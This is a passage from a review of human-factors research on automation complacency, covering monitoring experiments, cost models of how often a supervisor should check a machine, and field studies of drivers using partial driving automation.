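Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested people who had more to do than Thackray and Touchstone's students. According to Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Parasuraman and colleagues thought that Thackray and Touchstone had found no complacency because the session was short and the students had only one monitoring task. The number of tasks did turn out to matter a great deal, but the session is very unlikely to have been too short, since it lasted two hours and Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency after about 20 minutes.

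*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which twenty-four adults did three tasks on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps, and supervised an automated monitor of four engine gauges. The researchers told them to focus on the target and the fuel, but also to catch any fault that the monitor missed.

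Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the monitor caught one, a red light came on and the monitor corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to press a key. After that the fault disappeared, and the screen did not show that it had been missed.

For some people the monitor's reliability was constant, with half of this group having a monitor that caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten minutes and the other half one that caught 9. For everyone else it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82 percent of the monitor's misses when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when it was constant. The monitor did equally well on average in both conditions, but at those rates person and monitor together would catch about 95 percent of all faults in the variable condition and 81 percent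 in the constant one.

In a second experiment, people supervised only the gauges and caught nearly all of the monitor's misses, whether or not its reliability varied.

| Other tasks | Who watched the gauges | Monitor's reliability | Faults that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The person alone, during practice | No monitor | A high proportion |
| Yes | Monitor and person | Varied | 82% of the monitor's misses |
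| Yes | Monitor and person | Constant | 33% of the monitor's misses |
| No | Monitor and person | Varied or constant | Nearly all of the monitor's misses |

People with other work most likely moved their attention to it once the monitor took over the gauges. The faults must have been visible, because people who did nothing but watch caught nearly all of them. A vigilance decrement should also have appeared at least as clearly in that group. The three tasks together were not too much for people, since they caught most faults in practice when they did everything by hand.

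Freeing people's attention for other work is also a reason to automate a task. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people kept the target centred more accurately while software did one of their other two tasks, because they had shifted their attention from the automated task to the centring.

It is harder to explain why constant reliability made such a difference. People whose monitor missed seven of every sixteen faults did no better than people whose monitor missed two, and it is hard to believe that anyone trusted a monitor that missed nearly half the faults. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine always behaves in the same way. This fits the timing, because the groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes but did in every later period. It also fits the last 20 minutes, when the researchers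 switched the monitor off and people used to constant reliability caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the others. The researchers recorded detections, not opinions, so they did not test the explanation directly.

### Moving the gauges

Most real automation fails far less often than seven times in ten minutes. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used the same simulation with a single failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss the failure when they also had the other tasks to do, and fewer noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. So both a vigilance decrement and competition from other tasks can affect the same person.

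In the original experiments the gauges were at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so people may have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Prinzel reports that people still monitored poorly when the automation caught a constant 87.5 percent of faults, and still monitored well when its reliability varied.

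Duley and colleagues went further in 1997 and laid the gauges over the target that people were tracking. People now had to look at that part of the screen to track the target, but they still missed failures. They could look at or very near a faulty gauge without noticing the fault.

Eye tracking of air traffic controllers shows that people also miss automation failures partly because they look at the display less. In 2005 Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance when it worked, but when it failed to predict one conflict, fewer controllers caught that conflict than when they worked without the aid. Those who missed it had looked at the radar display less often than when they worked without the aid.

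These findings call for different remedies. If a controller rarely looks at the radar, a designer can make the display more prominent or prompt the controller to check it. A controller who looks at the display but notices nothing needs a signal strong enough to interrupt their other work.

### Checking without noticing

People can also look without noticing when they are deliberately checking a machine's advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and the students had to work out the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group worked without one.

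The researchers hid each tank level and flow reading until a student clicked on it, so the computer logged which ones each student opened before accepting a diagnosis. They told the students that the diagnostic aid was not perfect and that they should check it. The students opened about 93 percent of the readings they needed to do so. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a false diagnosis.

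Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the false diagnosis, while only 1 of the 14 students without an aid got the same fault wrong. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, but those who accepted the false diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. They had apparently kept checking the readings without taking in what they saw.

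A click shows that a reading was on the screen, but not whether the person understood it and trusted the aid over it. Manzey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 88 students, and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had responded to a false diagnosis. They asked what the student had just checked and what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the false diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened it all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much too low. The other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway.

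Some of those four might have noticed the readings and forgotten them within moments. But only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall everything they had checked, so forgetting probably explains little of the difference. These numbers are too small to estimate how common each kind of error is, but they do show that a log of completed checks is poor proof of monitoring, which was Bainbridge's objection to logbooks.

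### Time on watch with other work to do

The experiments on keeping watch mostly used a single task, so they don't show how attention changes over time when people have several. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tested 123 participants in two experiments. In a driving simulation lasting about 12 minutes, people tracked a moving target while responding to some signals and withholding responses to others. Performance declined, more so when signals came quickly, and the decline began at different times for different measures.

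Rann and Almor think that overload, boredom and a changing sense of which task is worth the effort all contribute. Their results fit that view, but almost any result would fit an explanation that combines several causes. In the first experiment, everyone did the signal task alone before combining it with driving, so they were more practised and possibly more tired when they multitasked. They also had no automation to supervise. Their results still show that one measure can get worse while another stays steady, so a researcher studying complacency who records only one may miss a decline.

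Casner and Schooler (2015) studied airline pilots doing their routine monitoring duties. Other tasks kept interrupting the pilots and made them miss things, but their monitoring did not get steadily worse over time. When nothing interrupted them, they reported frequent mind wandering. They often saved it for moments when little was likely to happen, but if no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

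This differs from monitoring Mackworth's clock, because the pilots knew roughly when they would need to pay attention and could plan around it. Planning works well for expected events, such as reaching an altitude, but less well for a failure, which can come at any time. A quieter cockpit would not remove the misses, because pilots with no other task can still be distracted by their own thoughts.

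### Experience, training and trust

The controllers and airline pilots were professionals, so inexperience cannot explain their misses. According to the 2010 review, simple practice does not cure complacency. This may be because people who practice with a machine that works properly mostly learn that checking is unnecessary.

Practice in which the machine fails seems to help more. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the aid give half the students a false diagnosis at the start. When it gave another at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. All the students had read that the aid could be wrong, so experiencing a failure did more than a written warning. Whether the aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference.

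A single failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen an early failure opened 97 percent of the readings they needed, and the rest opened 92 percent. Two hours is too short to show whether pilots who see a failure in training would remember it months later, as an airline would want.

The students rated their trust in the aid several times during the session. An early failure lowered their ratings sharply, and the ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the students' checking remained almost complete throughout. A supervisor who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the effect of the failure had worn off.

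Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, also found a weak link between trust and behaviour. Seventeen military aviators did several simulated flight tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. Neither their general willingness to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how they used it. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust. It also measured whether the aviators used the automation, not whether they checked it, and a pilot can leave an autopilot on while still watching it closely.

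Some people are more prone to complacency than others, but researchers have had limited success in predicting who. Prinzel cites a study by Singh and colleagues that found only a modest relationship between people's scores for "complacency potential" and how well they monitored automation. In Prinzel's own study, people who were more confident in their ability to monitor were less prone to complacency, but they made less use of automation to manage their workload and were more prone to other lapses of awareness. Employers who select operators for this confidence could therefore get careful monitors who take on too much work.

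### How much to automate

A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a job, especially later steps such as choosing an action and carrying it out. In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave each of the three aided groups a different version of the aid. One version only diagnosed the fault. Another also listed the actions to take. The most automated version carried out those actions once the student approved its diagnosis.

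Students with the most automated version ordered the repair after 21 seconds on average, compared with 28 seconds for students with either of the other versions, and kept the oxygen level closer to its target. They also skipped more of the checks for the most complicated faults. In the last 40 minutes, everyone had to work without an aid. Students who had used either of the two simpler versions controlled the system by hand better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated version did slightly worse. The false diagnosis fooled 5 of the 14 students with the most automated aid, compared with 6 and 7 in the other two groups, so more automation did not clearly make this error more likely.

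Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. The more a machine did, the better people and machine performed together while it worked, and the lower people's workload tended to be. But people also understood the situation less well and coped worse when the machine failed. These problems were most likely when a machine went from analysing information to recommending or choosing an action. A plausible reason is that people can follow a recommendation without first understanding the situation, as they would need to do to choose for themselves.

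Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose two aids each fail once in 1,000 cases. With the simpler aid, operators mishandle 3 percent of routine cases and 30 percent of failures. With the more automated one, they mishandle 1 percent of routine cases and 60 percent of failures. Over 100,000 cases, the more automated aid prevents about 2,000 routine mistakes and adds 30 mistakes during failures. It is the better choice unless a mishandled failure is more than about 67 times as harmful as a routine mistake, which is probably not true in a warehouse but could easily be true in an aircraft.

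The trade-off may also be weaker in real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning challenged it in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), using research with nuclear power plant operators in realistic simulators. When automation fails, trained operators can draw on procedures, colleagues and years of knowledge of their plant, which students in a laboratory mostly lack. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that the trade-off can occur than of its size in a particular control room.

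### Adding a second person

Organisations that worry about one inattentive monitor often add another. If one person misses 20 percent of faults, two people who miss faults independently should both miss only 4 percent. But people who know that someone else is checking may try less hard, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey studied 36 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. Each person ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and supervised an automated system that made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings. Some people worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's joint result would count. The automation never failed.

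People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Those with a partner checked slightly less as time passed, while those alone checked slightly more. Counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked, pairs averaged 125, but the difference from the 112 for one person was not statistically significant. Pairs checked clearly more than one person only in the first eight minutes or so.

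Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second monitor. In their experiment it seems to have cancelled much of the benefit, but perhaps not all. Pairs left an average of 19 diagnoses unchecked, compared with 32 for single monitors. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have left only about 7. The experiment had too few participants to establish whether the pairs' improvement over single monitors was real.

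Suppose that a monitor who misses 20 percent of faults alone is put in a pair, and that each member of the pair misses 40 percent because the other is there. Together they miss 16 percent, so doubling the staff reduces missed faults by only 4 percentage points. If each misses 45 percent, the pair is no better than one person. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan in which every added person makes each member of the crew about 15 percent less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

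Two people can also miss the same things without any loafing, because they may read the same misleading display, rely on the same aid or be busy at the same moment. If half of the 20 percent are faults that nobody at that display would notice, two diligent and otherwise independent people would still miss about 11 percent, and adding a third person would hardly help. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that pairs made as many errors of omission and commission with an automated aid as single people did. The researchers did not record how much each person checked, so their results cannot show whether loafing or shared blind spots were the cause.

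The chemical plant experiment encouraged loafing by rewarding only the joint result. An organisation could instead make each monitor answer for their own checks, or give them different evidence to look at. Different evidence also deals with shared blind spots, which extra effort would not remove. It costs more, though, because someone has to provide the second source.

### From the laboratory to the control room

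The most reliable automated monitor in the 1993 experiment missed two faults every ten minutes, whereas an operator in a modern plant might wait months for a missed fault. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that complacency could impair performance even when automation was 99 to 100 percent reliable, and the research on rare targets makes this likely.

Most of the subjects were students, and missing a fault had no consequences for them. Professionals face more serious consequences and know their systems better. They also have more experience of automation working as it should, which could make them check less. The studies of controllers and pilots suggest that professionals' advantages do not prevent misses. However, these studies involved few people, and a pilot in a study knows that someone is watching.

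Short sessions are harder to make up for, because researchers can watch people adjust to a new machine over hours, but habits and manual skills change over months and years. Manzey and colleagues accept that their experiment may underestimate how much skill people lose. Thackray and Touchstone wanted long field studies, with occasional failures inserted into real or very realistic work. Inserted failures would also let an employer measure how often workers notice them, as fake weapons do in airport screening, though nobody can safely insert a real failure into a passenger flight. Studies of drivers who use automation in their own cars come closer to everyday use.

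The people in the 1993 experiment were told to focus on two tasks and also to supervise a third. Nobody told them how many seconds they could safely leave the gauges alone, or how much worse their tracking could get in exchange for catching another fault. Without those figures, the experiment could not show how they should have divided their time, even if it had used experienced operators and collected years of data. The detection rate of 33 percent shows only that they often looked too late.

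## Mathematical models of how often a monitor should look

Each time a person with other work to do looks at the automation, they lose time for that work. But if they look too rarely, a failure can do more harm because it goes unnoticed for longer. A perfectly rational monitor would look just often enough to minimize the total loss from interrupted work and unnoticed failures. Engineers, who call each look a sample, have tried since at least the 1960s to calculate how often that is.

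### Keeping track of a moving pointer

John Senders, a pioneer of this research, began with the Nyquist–Shannon theorem from communications engineering. Reconstructing a wave from separate readings requires at least two readings per cycle. He reasoned that the same should apply to a person watching a dial. If the pointer's fastest swings take ten seconds each, the person has to look every five seconds. In general, if a pointer's fastest movements repeat W times a second, a rate called its bandwidth, the person has to look 2W times a second.

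Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, which is close to the theory. When five other students watched six dials, the figure was 0.18 + 0.61W. They looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as needed and at the fastest only half as often as needed. Senders thought they might have forgotten what the slow dials showed and looked again. They may also have needed fewer looks at the fast dials because they could see a pointer's speed as well as its position, which halves the number of looks the theorem requires. But people could see the speed in both experiments, so this does not explain why the results differed.

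Senders doubted that people really look at fixed intervals. Someone who sees a pointer close to its limit will probably look again sooner than someone who sees it in the middle of its range. Jaime Carbonell built this into a model that treats the instruments as a queue waiting for attention. The risk from each instrument is the chance that it has crossed its limit, multiplied by how serious it would be to miss that. The chance grows while nobody looks at the instrument. The best strategy is always to look at the instrument with the highest risk.

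Senders could not record the pointers and the eye movements together, so he could not check whether people behaved like this. Eisma and colleagues recorded both while 86 students watched videos of six dials. The students looked more often at faster dials, much as Senders had found, but when they looked also depended on where the pointer was and how fast it was moving. How often they looked was closer to the theoretical rate when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where they were easier to glance at.

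These models suit a pointer that moves constantly. They are less useful for a machine that works for months and then suddenly stops, because the readings beforehand may contain no sign of the failure. The theorem gives the number of looks needed to follow a dial, but it leaves out costs, so it can't determine whether following the dial is worthwhile.

Thomas Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) added the drawbacks of looking to the calculation. It models a supervisor who resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. The supervisor estimates in advance how much another look would improve the settings, and chooses the waiting time with the greatest net benefit.

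People do not follow such a strategy exactly. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, had people predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each look and each prediction error. People tended to avoid long intervals between looks even when these were best. Like Senders's students with the slow dials, they looked too often, which is the opposite of complacency. However, unlike most people who supervise automation, they had no other task to attend to.

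### An illustration: losses that grow until someone looks

A simple example shows how the best interval between checks depends on a machine's reliability. Suppose a monitor checks the machine at regular intervals of length T, and each check costs c. Failures occur at a rate λ, and each failure causes losses at a rate L until the next check finds it.

Checking then costs c/T per unit of time. A failure is equally likely to come at any point between two checks, so it lasts for T/2 on average and costs LT/2. Failures occur at the rate λ, so they cost λLT/2 per unit of time. The total is:

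cost per unit of time = c/T + λLT/2

This assumes that failures are rare enough for two hardly ever to fall in the same interval. Longer intervals make the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means that c/T² = λL/2. The best interval is therefore:

T = √(2c/(λL))

Because of the square root, a failure rate 100 times lower makes the best interval only 10 times longer. The table compares two machines, assuming that each check costs 1 and each minute of failure costs 10.

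| | Fails once in 500 minutes | Fails once in 50,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between checks | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time before a check finds a failure | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Cost of checks per 1,000 minutes | 100 | 10 |
| Loss from failures per 1,000 minutes | 100 | 10 |

The person watching the more reliable machine takes ten times as long to find a failure. The burden of checking more often would outweigh the benefit of finding failures sooner, but an investigator who saw only the 50-minute delay might well call this person complacent.

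A person who checks half or twice as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25 percent. Even an investigator who knew all the costs would have trouble showing that this person had monitored badly.

### An illustration: a failure with a deadline

Many failures must be caught quickly to prevent harm. Suppose that a failure does no harm if the monitor finds it within a time τ, but does harm D otherwise. For a car drifting out of its lane, τ may be a second or two.

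If the checks are at least τ apart, each one can catch only a failure that began within the last τ. The chance of such a failure is about λτ, so a check saves λDτ on average. It costs c, and is therefore worth making only if:

λDτ > c

The monitor should check every τ if a check is worth making, and never look otherwise. Checking every τ catches every failure, so checking more often adds nothing.

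With c = 1, D = 10,000 and τ = 1 minute, the threshold is one failure per 10,000 minutes, or about one per week of continuous watch. A rational monitor checks a machine every minute if it fails more often than this, and never if it fails less often. The change is abrupt because a check made too late is worthless. If losses instead grew steadily after a failure, even a late check would prevent some of the loss.

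An employer who wants a person to catch such rare failures has to change one of the other quantities, and telling the person to be more careful changes none of them. A clearer display would make each check easier. Giving the person ten minutes to respond instead of one would make checks worthwhile for machines that fail as rarely as once in 100,000 minutes (about 69 days), and the person would have to look only every ten minutes.

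### What a missed failure proves

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this kind of reasoning in 2000 to criticise research on complacency. They argued that researchers cannot infer complacency from missed failures alone, but must show that the person looked less often than the optimal rate. They also objected to blaming the operator, because so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

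In the 1993 experiment, people caught only 33 percent of the faults that an automated monitor with constant reliability missed, but this rate alone doesn't show whether they looked often enough. They had ten seconds to respond to each fault, so someone who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds and noticed everything there would catch a third of the faults. Looking every 30 seconds is not often enough if missing a fault is serious, but it may be too often if the other tasks matter much more.

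Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto therefore repeated the experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker, and reported the results in the proceedings *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference* (Vincenzi, 2004). In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues had only watched people's scanning informally on video and had seen no systematic difference between the groups. With the eye tracker, Bagheri and Jamieson found that people whose monitor caught a constant 87.5 percent of faults went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group and caught the fewest of the monitor's misses. The gaps between their looks grew during the first half hour, then shrank towards those of the other groups over the rest of the two hours.

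*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) presents a cost model for judging whether people looked often enough. The model assigns a cost to the way a person divides attention between the automated task and the others. Applying it to data from earlier research showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had used a higher-cost strategy than the rest, but that their strategy became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this improvement was inconsistent with blaming complacency for the poor monitoring, presumably because complacent people should get worse as their confidence in the machine grows.

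In this model the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. A deadline for catching faults can produce this result, even though a rational monitor would normally look less often at a machine that rarely fails. In the 1993 experiment, the more reliable monitor missed one fault every 300 seconds on average, so a look had about a 1 in 30 chance of catching a fault within the ten-second deadline. With the less reliable monitor, the chance was about 1 in 9. Reliability therefore affects the best plan only if the penalty for a missed fault is between about 9 and 30 times the penalty for a look. Above that range, the best plan is to look every ten seconds in both cases, and below it, the best plan is never to look.

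The evidence against complacency is weaker than Bagheri and Jamieson suggest. People who looked too rarely at first were complacent by most definitions, even if they later corrected themselves. It is also uncertain whether they did correct themselves, because only six people in the eye-tracking experiment had constant, highly reliable automation, and the groups did not differ significantly in how their gaps between looks changed over time. The research does show that time between looks is a better measure than missed faults alone, because it can be compared with a calculated optimum.

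Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discussed the criticism in their 2010 review of complacency. They accepted that researchers need a standard for judging complacency, but pointed to experiments that had measured attention directly, such as the one that tracked air traffic controllers' eyes.

This answers the complaint that researchers infer complacency only from misses, but it does not establish how often a monitor should look. A controller with a good aid should look at the radar less often, which is part of the aid's benefit. If the aid catches nine conflicts out of ten and losses grow steadily, the formula above makes the best interval about three times as long. In their life-support experiments, Manzey and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a check as complete only if it covered every reading needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. That standard is clear and easy to measure, but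 whether a complete check is worth making every time depends on how often the aid is wrong.

### Attention, beliefs and who bears the cost

Both illustrations assume that a person who looks at a failure notices it, but in the experiments with gauges and diagnostic aids, people could look straight at a failure and miss it. If each look has only a 50 percent chance of revealing a failure and losses grow steadily, a failure lasts for 1.5 intervals on average instead of half an interval. The monitor of the less reliable machine in the table should then check about every 6 minutes instead of every 10. With a deadline, poor attention instead halves the value of each check, so a rational monitor stops watching once failures are rarer than one in 5,000 minutes.

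People also have to remember to look, and the models do not include the effort of keeping track. A busy person without a timer can't check something every 100 minutes as easily as a computer can. Christopher Wickens and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a model of where people look. It combines how much an instrument stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often something is likely to happen there and how much that would matter. A rational monitor would ignore how much an instrument stands out unless that made looking easier or more informative. The model is therefore useful for predicting where people will look, but they may still be looking at the wrong things.

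The formulas also need a value for λ, which operators rarely know. A machine that has never failed may not have run for long enough. To be 95 percent confident that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 minutes, an operator would need about 30,000 minutes without a failure, or three weeks of continuous operation. Even then, the failure rate might rise after a software update or in bad weather.

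Operators who look rarely can also learn the wrong fault rate. Missed faults left no trace in the 1993 experiment, so a person who caught a third of the faults could have concluded that faults were only a third as common as they really were. If losses grow steadily, that person would wait about 1.7 times too long between checks, and would then have even fewer chances to discover the mistake. An optimal model can classify this as looking too rarely, although the person is acting rationally on a false belief. The remedy is better information about failures, such as inserted test faults, and more effort alone might not help much.

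Finally, operators bear the effort of checking and may be blamed for falling behind on other work, while much of the harm from an accident may fall on others, such as passengers or neighbours. Suppose that an operator counts only a tenth of the loss of 10,000 from a late response. A machine that fails once in 5,000 minutes is then worth checking every minute for society as a whole, but not for the operator, whose threshold is one failure in 1,000 minutes. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, so their interests are closer to those of the people they protect than a remote operator's are. Before calling either of them complacent, a researcher has to decide whose losses to include in the formula, and that choice depends on a judgment about responsibility that can't be derived mathematically.

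## Studies of drivers supervising partial automation

Drivers have a stronger reason to keep watch than many operators, because a hazard they miss can kill them. Many now supervise partial driving automation, which steers and controls speed while they watch the road and stay ready to take over. This is Level 2 on the car industry's scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (fully self-driving). Such a car may keep its lane and distance for an hour on the motorway and then fail to react to a vehicle sticking out into the lane. It often gives no warning because it has not detected the hazard.

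Drivers are therefore watching for rare, unpredictable signals over a long period, as Mackworth's subjects did. They also have other things to attend to, such as phones, food and passengers, like the people who neglected automated gauges. Simulator experiments have mostly tested whether drivers get worse at monitoring during a drive, and road studies have mostly tested whether they look at the road enough.

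### Stopped cars in the fog

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch for road hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Participants detected far fewer hazards as the drive went on and responded more slowly to those they did detect. They also found the work demanding and distressing.

Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up in which the same researchers tested 60 licensed drivers, mostly students. The simulated car drove itself along a straight rural road at 60 miles per hour in fog. For half of the drivers, it passed a car stopped at a junction every two seconds, and for the rest, every four seconds. Each stopped car was visible for only a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button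 when they saw one that did.

Drivers detected fewer hazards in the second ten minutes than in the first, after which detections roughly levelled off. In the easiest version, where cars came slowly and alternated between left and right, drivers caught 6 percent fewer hazards in the last ten minutes than in the first. In the hardest version, where cars came fast and on unpredictable sides, they caught 20 percent fewer. The difference between these declines was not statistically significant, but drivers clearly caught fewer hazards overall when cars came faster or on unpredictable sides. On average they rated their workload above the middle of the scale, and about the same in every version. The researchers suggest that drivers may not notice when monitoring gets harder, in which case they could not be relied on to switch the automation off.

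Greenlee and colleagues attributed the decline in detection to overload, partly because drivers' ability to tell dangerous cars from safe ones seemed to fall. But they measured that ability with A′, which can also fall when people become less willing to report hazards, and false alarms fell too. One car in ten had been dangerous during practice, about twice the rate in the main drive, so drivers may have learned that hazards were rarer. In the 2018 experiment, however, false alarms stayed level, which is not easily explained by drivers becoming less willing to report hazards. The experiments provide stronger evidence that detection declines than they do for any particular cause.

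These results are also a poor guide to how often drivers miss hazards on real roads. The follow-up presented 32 or 64 dangerous cars in 40 minutes, and each one vanished before the simulated car reached it, so a miss had no consequences. A lorry across a motorway on a clear day stays in view for much longer than a third of a second. But the researchers had taken away the drivers' phones and watches, which real drivers keep. The drivers got worse at detecting hazards even though they were doing what a Level 2 system requires of them.

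Dick de Waard and colleagues tested a much rarer failure in 1999. The automation in their simulator failed only once, and half the drivers did not retake control. A single failure is closer to what happens in a real car, where a driver may have no recent failure to learn from. However, it yields only one yes-or-no result per driver, so it cannot show whether attention declined during the drive. Some drivers may also have noticed the problem and waited to see what the car would do, which is safe in a simulator.

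Simulated roads tend to be emptier than real ones. In their review of driving studies, Cabrall and colleagues found that 48 percent of simulator tasks included other traffic, compared with 91 percent of tasks on real roads. Traffic gives drivers a reason to watch the road, but it also creates more hazards that they can miss.

### A month with a borrowed Volvo

Researchers can avoid these artificial conditions by recording people's ordinary driving. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes such naturalistic studies, in which cameras and other sensors collect data for days, months or years without a strict experimental design.

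Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 each for four weeks and reported the results in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering. The researchers recorded when drivers handled a phone or the car's electronics and when they took both hands off the wheel. Drivers became more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist as the weeks passed. With cruise control alone, they did them about as often as in manual driving, or less often.

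The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, publicised the trial in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). It later corrected errors in the video coding and reported that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the start. This figure probably mixes up two comparisons. A later analysis of the same ten drivers gives an odds ratio of 17.4 for Pilot Assist against manual driving in the last two weeks of the trial, and 9.6 for the change over time. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the larger one runs from 3 to 88.

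That analysis comes from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). The researchers added two more groups to the original one, which they called group A. The table shows the share of time drivers spent using their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. It covers motorways and similar roads.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
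|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Total hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Total hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

At first, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted with it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. Its drivers had newer software, drove much more and received training that emphasised the system's benefits, so the study cannot show which of these caused the difference.

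The results for groups A and B are based on very little driving with Pilot Assist. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A used it for a total of one hour and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of that time, or less than four minutes. Group B's increase came almost entirely from eating, grooming and similar activities during about 36 minutes of Pilot Assist, and its drivers almost never let go of the wheel. Group B was also more distracted with cruise control alone than in manual driving during the last two weeks, so cruise control did not appear harmless in every group.

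Taking both hands off the wheel may not be a reliable sign of inattention. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) found no relation between whether Tesla drivers kept their hands on the wheel and how they divided their glances between the road and elsewhere. A report from the German car industry association, the VDA, found that drivers using hands-off systems watched the road at least as well as drivers using hands-on ones. The industry has an interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent with the Tesla study.

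The comparison with manual driving is also weak because drivers chose when to use Pilot Assist. They may have switched it on in light traffic, when they would have felt freer to eat anyway. This would explain a difference between the two conditions even if the automation had no effect on attention. It explains the increase over time in groups A and B less convincingly, unless drivers gradually learned to save the system for easier stretches.

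Growing trust explains that increase more naturally, and it also fits a difference between two groups of drivers in Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), *Understanding the Impact of Technology*. According to the AAA Foundation's (2020) summary, using cruise control and steering assistance together raised one group's odds of doing a secondary task by 50 percent, and raised the odds of doing a task that occupied their eyes or hands by 80 percent. The other group was more distracted when driving manually, possibly because its drivers did not yet trust the automation.

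### Where Autopilot drivers look

A camera pointed at the driver's face measures monitoring more directly than one pointed at the hands. In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on the motorway without any emergency. Drivers' glances away from the road were longer before they switched it off than afterwards. The most frequent and longest glances were down or to the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 percent of these lasted more than two seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels over 60 metres in that time. Drivers did not compensate by looking ahead for longer between glances.

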